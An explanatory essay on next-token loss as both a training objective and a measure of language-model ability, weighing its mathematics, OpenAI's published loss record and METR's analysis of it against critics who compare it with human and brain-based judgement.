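# Next-token loss and human judgement as measures of what a language model learns

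## What next-token loss scores and what a human judge weighs

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it lists the tokens that might come next, with a probability for each. Tokens are words or parts of words, four to five characters long on average in English. Developers build a model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the text. The next-token loss is a number that measures how well the predictions fit the text. Developers train the model to lower this number, and they often use it again afterwards to measure how good the model is.

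Critics often object that next-token loss is a crude, context-free measure of correctness. It compares a prediction with the token that happened to follow, whereas a person reading the same sentence considers whether it is true, whether it answers the question, who wrote it and what would happen if it were wrong. Critics therefore expect models trained on the loss alone to be unreliable. We can use arithmetic to check what the formula contains, but whether these models are unreliable is an empirical question, because a model might have to learn a good deal about truth and purpose to predict text well.

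### From tokens to a loss

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) describes the usual training procedure. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in the paper's experiments. At each position in a sequence of tokens, the model gives every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program then changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, by a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss, and moves on to more text.

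For a passage of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, the next-token loss is the average of these costs:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

The bar means "given", so each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. This quantity is also called cross-entropy, log loss or log-perplexity, and it is measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 18 means the average loss is the same as if the model were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens at every step.

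A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a model with 405 million parameters, small by current standards, to a loss of 2.88 nats on English web text, which is a perplexity of about 18. The loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A program that encodes this text using the model's probabilities needs, on average, 2.88 nats per token, or about 4.2 bits.

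The 2.88 comes from held-out data, text that the researchers kept out of training. A model can score well on its training text by memorising it, so only unseen text shows whether it has learned something general. Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that models trained on very large corpora often go through each piece of text only once or a few times, and that their loss on held-out text is then almost the same as their training loss.

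### Why the loss cannot reach zero

A loss of zero would require the model to give probability 1 to every token that came next. No model can do this on ordinary text, because writers have choices. Suppose that after a certain opening 70 per cent of writers put "sofa" and 30 per cent put "couch". A model that gave exactly those probabilities would have the lowest possible average loss, which is 0.61 nats. A model that gave each word a probability of one half would average 0.69 nats, with the extra 0.08 due to the error in its probabilities.

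The split holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. Then

expected loss = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sums run over the vocabulary. The term −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains for a perfect predictor. The term Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is never negative. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and the entropy depends strictly on the data and on nothing in the model. Training can therefore shrink only the divergence.

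Papadopoulos and colleagues use a toy case to show how much of a loss can be entropy. Their dataset is the 81 lines of the multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9. A model that has mastered the table predicts the digits of each product with certainty, so those digits add nothing to its loss. It cannot predict which two numbers the next line will multiply, and each of those adds 2.2 nats. Its loss is therefore 4.4 nats a line, even though its arithmetic is perfect.

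Errors of understanding, on the other hand, add to the divergence. Arora and Goyal use a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd made famous, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it divergence. The loss therefore reflects some failures of comprehension, but Arora and Goyal stress that nobody can tell how much of a model's loss on a given word is entropy and how much is the model's own error "without asking humans". If two models predict the same text in the same tokens, however, the entropy cancels, and the difference between their losses is entirely a difference in divergence.

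The floor for English is an open question. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss per character changes as four models receive more preceding text. On web pages, the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, the longest stretch they tried, with no sign of levelling off, though on poetry it seemed to level off. The web results fit an old conjecture that the entropy per character would approach zero if the context grew without limit. Even if the conjecture is right, the average over any real passage stays above zero because its early tokens have little text before them.

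### One bad token in ten

Suppose a model is scored on two ten-word sentences, with each word counted as one token. The first is an instruction on a ward, "Give the patient 5 mg of morphine every four hours," and the second is from a story, "She sat down on the sofa and read the paper." In each sentence, the model gives nine tokens a probability of 0.9 and the remaining one a probability of 0.1. The badly predicted token is "5" in the instruction and "sofa" in the story, where most of the probability went to "couch".

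In both cases, nine tokens have a loss of 0.105 nats each and the tenth has a loss of 2.303, so the total is 3.251 nats and the average is about 0.325, which gives a perplexity of about 1.38. The tenth token accounts for 71 per cent of the total, so it strongly affects the average. But the average is the same whether that token gives a drug dose or names a piece of furniture.

Where the model put the remaining 0.9 of the probability matters too. It could have gone on "five", which would give the patient the same dose, or on "50", a tenfold overdose. The loss on the actual token is 2.303 nats either way, because the formula uses only that token's probability.

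Statisticians call this property locality, and it makes the score computable for whole texts. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a rule that needed the probability of every one could not be computed in practice. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities, so exaggerating or hedging lowers the expected score. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain that the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule that is also local. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) states the result for differentiable rules and credits it to Bernardo (1979).

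Shao and colleagues avoided the problem of size by scoring one token at a time, and trained models with the Brier score, which also takes account of how the model spreads the rest of its probability. In the morphine example, the Brier score would be worse if the whole 0.9 were on one wrong token than if it were spread over nine, but it would be the same whether that one token was "five" or "50". Next-token loss and the Brier score both take only probabilities as input, so neither accounts for how harmful an error is. A developer could multiply the loss on dose tokens by a hundred, but a person would first have to decide which tokens are dangerous and how dangerous they are.

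### What "context-free" can mean

Every probability in the formula depends on the preceding text, so it is wrong to call the prediction "context-free". Measurements by Scheibner and colleagues show that this dependence reaches back thousands of characters. The probability of "5" in the ward instruction might well depend on a patient's age given several paragraphs earlier.

Next-token loss applies the same rule to every token, with the same weight, whatever the token is for and whatever would follow from getting it wrong. The correct token is always the one the author wrote, so if the author wrote a falsehood, a model that predicted it scores better on that token than one that predicted the truth. Similarly, if a programmer named a variable "total", a model that put its probability on "sum" scores badly, though the program would run just as well with either name. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits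 of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes this point about code in general. Many different token sequences meet the same specification, so the raw text stays unpredictable even where tests could be used to check whether the program works.

### What a person weighs

Someone checking the morphine instruction would ask whether 5 mg is a correct dose (truth), whether it is correct for this patient (relevance), and whether it conflicts with the line above (consistency). They would also consider what the text is for, because the same sentence in a novel needs no checking. They would trust a hospital protocol more than an anonymous post, and would spend longer checking when a mistake could do more harm. The loss has no term for any of these considerations, but several may affect it indirectly, to the extent that authors wrote with them in mind.

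However, people weigh such considerations differently, so "human judgement" is not a single standard to compare the loss with. Majumdar helps to explain why by dividing the uncertainty about a task's right output into a part that more information would remove and a part that would remain because the answer depends on the reader's taste or culture. Two doctors who disagree about a dose may agree once both know the patient's weight, but two readers of a poem may still disagree however much they learn about it. Majumdar also compared the best scores of language models on a range of benchmarks. On most of the writing benchmarks, the leading models had similar scores well below full marks, while on the mathematics benchmarks where their scores were similar, they were close to perfect. That fits his account, though models with similar training might also score alike because they share the same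 weaknesses.

Judging text is a different skill from predicting the next token. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) compared people and models on the same prediction task and found that people did worse than even small language models. But a reader who could not have guessed the next word can still see at once that a paragraph is nonsense.

The objection also compares a machine's training signal with a person's finished judgement, when the proper counterpart is whatever signal the brain learns from. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, people develop their sense of truth and relevance at least partly from a signal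 about as crude as next-token loss. The theory does not show that language models develop the same sense, but it does mean that the crudeness of a signal is weak evidence about what a learner gains from it.

### A training signal and a yardstick

The loss is therefore used both to train models and to compare them, and it could do one well and the other badly. How well it works for training depends on what it leads a model to learn. It is a good way to compare models if the one with the lower loss is also better for people's purposes.

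OpenAI recently published its own loss record, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe as covering 13 models, all scored on one fixed set of held-out text from the company's codebase. Using a fixed set is essential for comparing models by loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that different tokenizers and training data produce different scores, which makes comparison between companies hard. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer tokens raises the loss per token, even if the model is no worse, because there is more to predict in each token. Scheibner and colleagues dealt with this by converting their results to loss per character.

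Next-token loss also applies to only one stage of a model's training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict a large body of text. The resulting base model may answer a question, or may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good responses, people's preferences between responses, and problems whose answers a program can check. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. He adds that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it tracks the performance people perceive.

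The assistants that people use today are therefore not the product of the loss alone, and the objection in its strict form concerns base models. After pretraining, training on example responses normally uses the same loss formula, but human judgement enters through the choice of text to predict. Shao and colleagues, for instance, used a standard set of 52,000 demonstrations of a model following instructions.

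Views on next-token loss fall roughly into three groups. Some people think it is a sufficient measure of what a model learns, because to predict text well enough a model must learn whatever produced the text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, comes close to this view when he writes that the other methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Others think the loss is too crude, because an average over tokens leaves out truth, purpose and how serious mistakes are. A third group treats it as one measure among several. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on AI development on it.

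## The case that prediction loss is enough

People who think next-token loss is a sufficient measure start from the idea that predicting text is the same problem as compressing it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training "a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)". The expected loss is lowest only for a model that gives every token its true probability. Proponents argue that a model can approach those probabilities only by learning about people and the world they write about, because text comes from both. If that is right, a developer has no need to add truth or relevance to the formula, because a model will need them anyway to lower the loss.

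### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, giving each one a smaller interval as long as its probability. If "sofa" has a probability of 0.7 and "couch" 0.3, "sofa" gets 0 to 0.7 and "couch" gets 0.7 to 1. The encoder keeps the interval for the token that came next, divides it among the tokens that might follow, and repeats this to the end of the text. The length of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the text, and any number inside it identifies the whole text.

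Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 leave a stretch of length 1/16, which takes about four bits to identify. In general, a stretch of length L takes about −log₂ L bits, which is the total loss on the text converted from nats to bits. The receiver runs the same model, divides the line in the same way and recovers the tokens.

The conversion also works in reverse. A compressor that turns a text into a file of b bits has in effect given that text a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so shorter files correspond to more probable texts. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948, which Pachocki links to for the equivalence, established that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source. A compressor whose model has the wrong probabilities uses, on average, the entropy plus the KL divergence, so the extra bits measure the model's error exactly.

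Good compression can require understanding, because the best way to compress data can be to know the rule that produced it. For example, a list of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 lines. Storing the answers one by one, at up to 20 bits each, takes about two megabytes, but a program that multiplies takes a few hundred bytes and gets every line right.

The loss does not count the size of the model, so a large enough model could achieve a low loss by storing the answers. Testing on held-out text partly addresses this, since a model that had memorised half the lines would fail on the other half. Another method accounts for model size without sending a trained model. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and training program. The sender encodes the first piece of text, both train their copies of the model on it, and the sender encodes the next piece with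 the slightly better model. The total file size is then the size of the training program plus the sum of the losses on each piece, measured before the model trains on it. A model that learns a rule after ten examples produces a smaller file than one that needs ten thousand.

According to Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training models, the thinking behind GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in 2025, was that models that learn quickly compress efficiently, and so a small improvement in loss can bring a disproportionately large change in behaviour. The link between learning and compression follows from the accounting above. The claim about behaviour is empirical, and the theory of compression doesn't determine how large the change should be.

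### Why only the true probabilities win

For two possible words, it takes only a few lines to prove that the logarithmic score is strictly proper. Let p be the true probability of "sofa" and q the model's. The expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope as q varies is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q).

The slope is negative when q is below p, zero when they are equal and positive when q is above p. The curve therefore has a single lowest point, at q = p.

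Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a developer scored the model by the probability it gave to the correct word. If 70 per cent of writers put "sofa" and the rest put "couch", a model that matched those proportions would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a model that gave "sofa" a probability of 1 would score 0.70. Training on this score would therefore produce a model that always gave "sofa" a probability of 1. Under next-token loss, that model's loss would be infinite the first time somebody wrote "couch".

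The true probability of a token also depends on everything that came before it. Suppose British writers use "sofa" rather than "couch" 90 per cent of the time, American writers do so 10 per cent of the time, and half the text comes from each group. A model that ignores nationality can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that infers the writer's nationality from earlier spellings, such as "colour" three paragraphs before, can use the right probabilities for that writer, and its average loss falls to 0.33 nats. The difference of 0.37 nats (the figures are rounded) is called the mutual information between the writer's nationality and the word. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours a model that infers nationality, even though the loss formula has no term for it.

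The same calculation applies to anything that affects what people write and leaves some trace in the earlier text, such as a patient's weight, the motive of a character or the law that governs a contract. Most of the argument depends on this step. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expressed it by saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

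Researchers have found some of the mechanisms that models learn by predicting text. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how a model predicts where the line breaks fall in a text, which depends on how full the current line is and whether the next word will fit. The model represents these quantities as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates the curves, which corresponds to comparing numbers. No programmer designed this method, and it is very different from a table of which token usually follows which. But line-breaking is a small and very regular problem, and a model could solve it this way while using much shallower methods to handle motives or contracts.

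### No ceiling at human ability

Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. GPTs, OpenAI's family of language models, are trained to predict text. He argues that people confuse the two tasks when they make the common reply that a model that learns to predict human writing can become at most as capable as people.

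His clearest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. This is easy for small primes but extremely hard for very large ones, even though the writer still only has to multiply. The product determines the factors, so their entropy is zero and all of the loss on those tokens is divergence, which only a better method of factoring can remove.

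Ordinary text has the same asymmetry in less extreme forms. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists may not have been able to foresee. A news story may report events that no reader could have predicted the day before. An author may spend days on a passage, but the model has to predict each token of it in a fixed number of computational steps. Even to predict which error a particular person will make in a sum, a model needs some grasp of the sum and of the person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play someone bad at arithmetic without being bad at it herself.

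Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Several readers objected that "being a human" is not a task with a fixed level of difficulty, and that more intelligent humans are better at it too. He then endorsed a narrower reading, that human ability is not enough to do the task perfectly, so the loss continues to reward improvement beyond it. This version is correct, and it refutes the argument that models must stop at the level of the people who wrote their training text.

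The argument leaves open what any real model will learn. One reply to the post described a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who guesses at random still wins a third of the time. The difficulty of perfect play doesn't make that player a great codebreaker. Similarly, a model can lower its loss a lot on easier material without ever learning to factor large numbers.

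Another reply asked whether a model learns to reason well in order to predict people, or reasons well by predicting what people would think. One could test this by comparing its direct forecast of a news event with the forecast it reaches by predicting, step by step, how a person would reason about the event. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps it learned from human writing. That ability is useful, but it gives less reason to expect the model to far surpass the people it learned from.

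The question also matters less in practice than it once did. A reviewer of the post wrote that by 2024 the case of a model trained only to predict human text was "academic", because developers were already adding synthetic data and training on human preferences.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki argues that if later methods mostly use what pretraining has supplied, then progress in training better compressors is "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". On this view, the loss measures a model's underlying intelligence, while its score on a particular test also reflects how well its developers have drawn that intelligence out.

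The developers of GPT-4.5 had a more practical reason to prefer the loss. According to Weights & Biases, they distrusted public benchmarks because training data from the internet often contains the questions or close variants of them. A company's private code is much less likely to be in that data.

OpenAI's record of prediction loss runs from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to the models of late 2026. Pachocki links loss values to abilities, giving about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the models that produced new mathematics. Raschka explains that these figures are in nats per token.

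| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models that produced new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the actual tokens. Giving every token that probability would produce the same loss. The best models' 47 per cent is not the share of tokens they predict correctly. In code, a model can be almost certain of many tokens, such as closing brackets, and very unsure of others, such as the name of a new function.

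The rise from 40 to 47 per cent between GPT-4 and a model that can do original mathematics is small per token, but it compounds over a passage because token probabilities multiply. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91. The same difference looks modest when measured as compression, since a 10,000-token file would shrink from about 1,640 bytes to 1,370. Both descriptions are accurate, but nobody in 2023 could have predicted from either that lowering the loss by 0.15 nats would lead to new mathematics.

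Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. He infers that, with the exception of the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. This is consistent with Pachocki's word "harnessing", since developers might have spent those years learning to use an intelligence that was already there. But in that case, anyone who followed only the loss would have missed nearly everything users noticed in that period.

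### The break in early 2026

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, analysed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the loss of the 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, which places the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability given to the right token grew by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 17 per cent a year after it.

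The steeper line covers only about nine months, so its slope depends on a handful of models. The earlier line fits its own period poorly, because the loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely changed from then to GPT-5.2. For both reasons, the exact ratio deserves little weight. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

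The cause may be OpenAI catching up rather than a new era of pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then succeeded. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to know this is what happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation. Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses supports it, because some of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main line of models back to a level that its largest model had already reached.

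OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small, and a small dataset can be unrepresentative. A model that happens to suit OpenAI's style of programming would look better than it is. An unusually hard file does little harm to the comparison, because every model predicts the same text and the file raises all their losses together.

A change of tokenizer could have distorted the curve more. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Its vocabulary is about twice as large as that of the tokenizer used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. That increase is larger than two years of improvement at the slow rate, so an uncorrected change could make real progress after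 GPT-4 look like a plateau. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Ord argues, among other things, that developers have been training recent models on more code, so a test made of code would exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides some evidence on this point. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material that postdated the models' training and correcting for tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his results on how loss relates to ability hardly changed with the choice of text.

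This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov could not test OpenAI's closed models, which may have been trained on an unusual amount of code. His correlations were also weaker between individual datasets than between the broad mixtures. OpenAI's record is based on a single source of code, the kind of case where his results are least reassuring.

### What the theorem guarantees

The mathematics of the argument is sound, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. A strictly proper score guarantees the right answer at the optimum. No real model is at the optimum, and nobody knows how far away the best ones are, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. If the entropy is 0.70 nats per token, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 71 per cent of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same fall removed only 25 per cent. In either case, the loss gives only the total remaining error,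 which could be spread over variable names or concentrated in the few lines where a program handles someone's money.

The inference that a better predictor knows more of what the best predictor would know is therefore an empirical generalisation. It is plausible for knowledge that helps with many tokens, such as grammar or the usual behaviour of a programming language, since a model that lacks it will have a noticeably higher loss. It is less plausible for rare and difficult abilities. If factoring mattered for one token in a million, and learning it saved 5 nats each time, the average loss would fall by 0.000005 nats per token. Training would reward that ability, as Yudkowsky maintains, but much less than it would reward slightly better prediction of punctuation.

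The guarantee also concerns the distribution of text, so a model at the optimum predicts what people would write next, including falsehoods. Predicting a common falsehood well may require the model to represent that the claim is false, or only that people write it. Models of both kinds would have the same loss, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

### Setting limits by the loss

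Pachocki wants developers to use the loss for safety as well as research. He proposes that AI companies adopt common limits, and that each company commit not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. The limits would also take account of other measurements, so even he does not propose relying on the loss alone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's curve along with his objections to such limits.

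A limit on loss has an advantage over the obvious alternative, a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, pointing out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company could stay under a limit on computing power and still build much stronger models, but better pretraining would lower the loss.

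A company could raise the loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, however capable the model is otherwise. Developers are unlikely to try anything so obvious, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to look for subtler versions. Using a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because propriety assumes a forecaster who wants the best score.

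To choose where the limits go, the companies would also need to know which abilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted this. Pachocki's values for GPT-4 and for new mathematics are labels added after the models existed. Researchers can extend the curve to estimate when a model will reach a loss of 0.70, but they cannot tell from the curve alone what that model will be able to do, and the surest way to find out is to train one.

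## The case that prediction loss is too crude a judge

People who think next-token loss is too crude can accept the mathematics of compression and still object that the loss doesn't show whether a model's remaining errors matter. They make four main arguments.

The loss scores a model only on how well it matches the recorded token. In the board game Go, it would count a move that improves on the expert's as an error, even if that move won the game. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained its program AlphaGo on 30 million moves from expert games, until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time. According to *Process vs. Product*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, DeepMind wanted to beat the best players rather than copy them, so it then had the program play against itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games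 and defeated the original.

The loss also weights every token equally. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) complained that training a model to match human text does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym.

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the words a person actually wrote before it, so its wrong predictions never become part of the text it continues. When it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier ones, including any mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues note that this shift can make its output worse. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance at each token of making a mistake it can't recover from. It would get through 100 tokens without one 37 per cent of the time, and through 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent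 and permanent, so a model that corrects its mistakes would do much better.

Finally, the loss does not measure whether a source is reliable. A model lowers its loss by assigning higher probability to whatever people wrote, including careless and dishonest claims. A person can read a foolish forum post and learn that somebody believes it without coming to believe it too.

All four charges are true of the formula, but what they imply about trained models is harder to establish. Several critics have tried to establish this by comparing the loss with the signals people learn from.

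### Many training signals in the brain

Adam Marblestone runs the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that machine learning favours mathematically simple losses such as cross-entropy. He suspects that evolution built many specific losses for different parts of the brain and switched them on at different stages of development, which would give each part its own curriculum.

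*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, argues that survival and reproduction would make poor training signals, because an animal that had to learn from them would usually die before it learned anything. Evolution therefore needed intermediate rewards, such as food and warmth. Play and exploration also feel rewarding, long before the skills they build are useful.

Marblestone draws on Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution mostly fixed, and supplies the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. Humans and squirrels have similar learning machinery, but humans learn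 social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things.

A fixed set of rules can't contain concepts that a person learns later, so Byrnes has to explain how such rules respond to them. Marblestone illustrates the explanation with a spider. The steering subsystem has its own crude vision and makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the learning subsystem just before. Neurons that represent spiders predict the flinch well, so their connections to this group persist while useless ones weaken. Afterwards, the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to set off the reaction, although the steering subsystem has no concept of a spider and can't interpret English. Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and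 thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, including some for friendship, shame and laughter.

The Thought Assessors learn by prediction, much as a language model does, but they predict the body's own evaluations of a situation. A language model's training data includes such evaluations only where somebody wrote them down.

Some biological evidence fits the theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the area where the fly learns associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the remembered song of an older bird. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, whereas next-token loss would count a wrong note equally in practice and in performance. Asterisk also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate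 share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. But those regions also control hormones, temperature and breathing, so their complexity need not consist of training signals. Marblestone describes the details of the theory as far from validated.

He also told Patel that no one knows what the cortex is trained to do. He raised the possibility that it is a very general prediction engine that can predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model predicts only the next token from the earlier ones. If so, the largest part of the human learning system might be trained on something fairly close to a single predictive loss.

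His argument is mainly about efficiency. Patel had asked why models need so much more data than people do, and well-chosen signals could explain the difference. That doesn't rule out a simple loss leading to the same abilities with more data, which developers have.

### Emotions as a built-in judge

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, told Patel about a person who lost all emotion after brain damage. The person remained articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions shape what machine learning researchers call a value function, and that evolution hard-coded their influence.

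In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task and receives a grade at the end, perhaps after thousands of steps. A value function estimates how well the program is doing during the attempt. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. A teenager learning to drive can sense that they are driving badly without waiting for an instructor's mark, and can drive after about ten hours of practice.

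Next-token loss contains no such estimate. It measures how well the model predicted somebody else's next step, whether or not that step helped. But text is full of people assessing how things are going, in annotated chess games, code reviews and diaries, and a model might learn a value function by predicting them. Sutskever accepts that this could happen and says only that it isn't obvious. He also thinks a program can learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly. His evidence is one case he remembered reading about, in which an injury removed a person's emotions, and such an injury might damage decision-making in other ways too.

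Sutskever and Marblestone also disagree about where the human advantage comes from. Sutskever grants that evolution may have prepared people well for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and their distant ancestors did neither. He takes this as a sign that people have a better general method of learning, rather than a richer set of inherited instructions. If he is right, much of the gap would remain even if language models were trained on more signals.

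He also did not attribute all of a model's unreliability to pretraining. He described models that score well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when fixing the first, then bring back the first when fixing the second. Both of his explanations involve reinforcement learning after pretraining. It may make models too narrowly focused, or developers may design it with the tests in mind, which would make models with a limited ability to generalise look better than they are.

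### Reading a book and predicting it

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders, told Patel in October 2025 that models and people get different things from a book. A model picks up some knowledge as it predicts each token, he said, while a person treats the book as a set of prompts for thinking, discusses it with friends and reconciles it with what they already know. Karpathy would like pretraining to include a stage in which the model does the same.

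A model could write reflections on each chapter and then be trained on them. Karpathy thinks this doesn't work yet because, although each reflection looks good by itself, ten requests produce ten versions of the same thoughts, and a model that keeps training on its own output gets worse.

If somebody solved that problem, the model could learn from its reflections with the same next-token loss. Karpathy's complaint is therefore more about what models read than how the training program scores them. So is the main argument in *Process vs. Product*, that models see finished stories and working code but not the editing and debugging that produced them. The essay describes a remedy Google tried, a tool trained on the sequence of edits programmers made while writing code. Starting from a blank file, the tool predicted one edit after another and built up a program roughly as a programmer would, beginning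 with a working skeleton. It was still trained to predict, but its training data included the process of writing the code.

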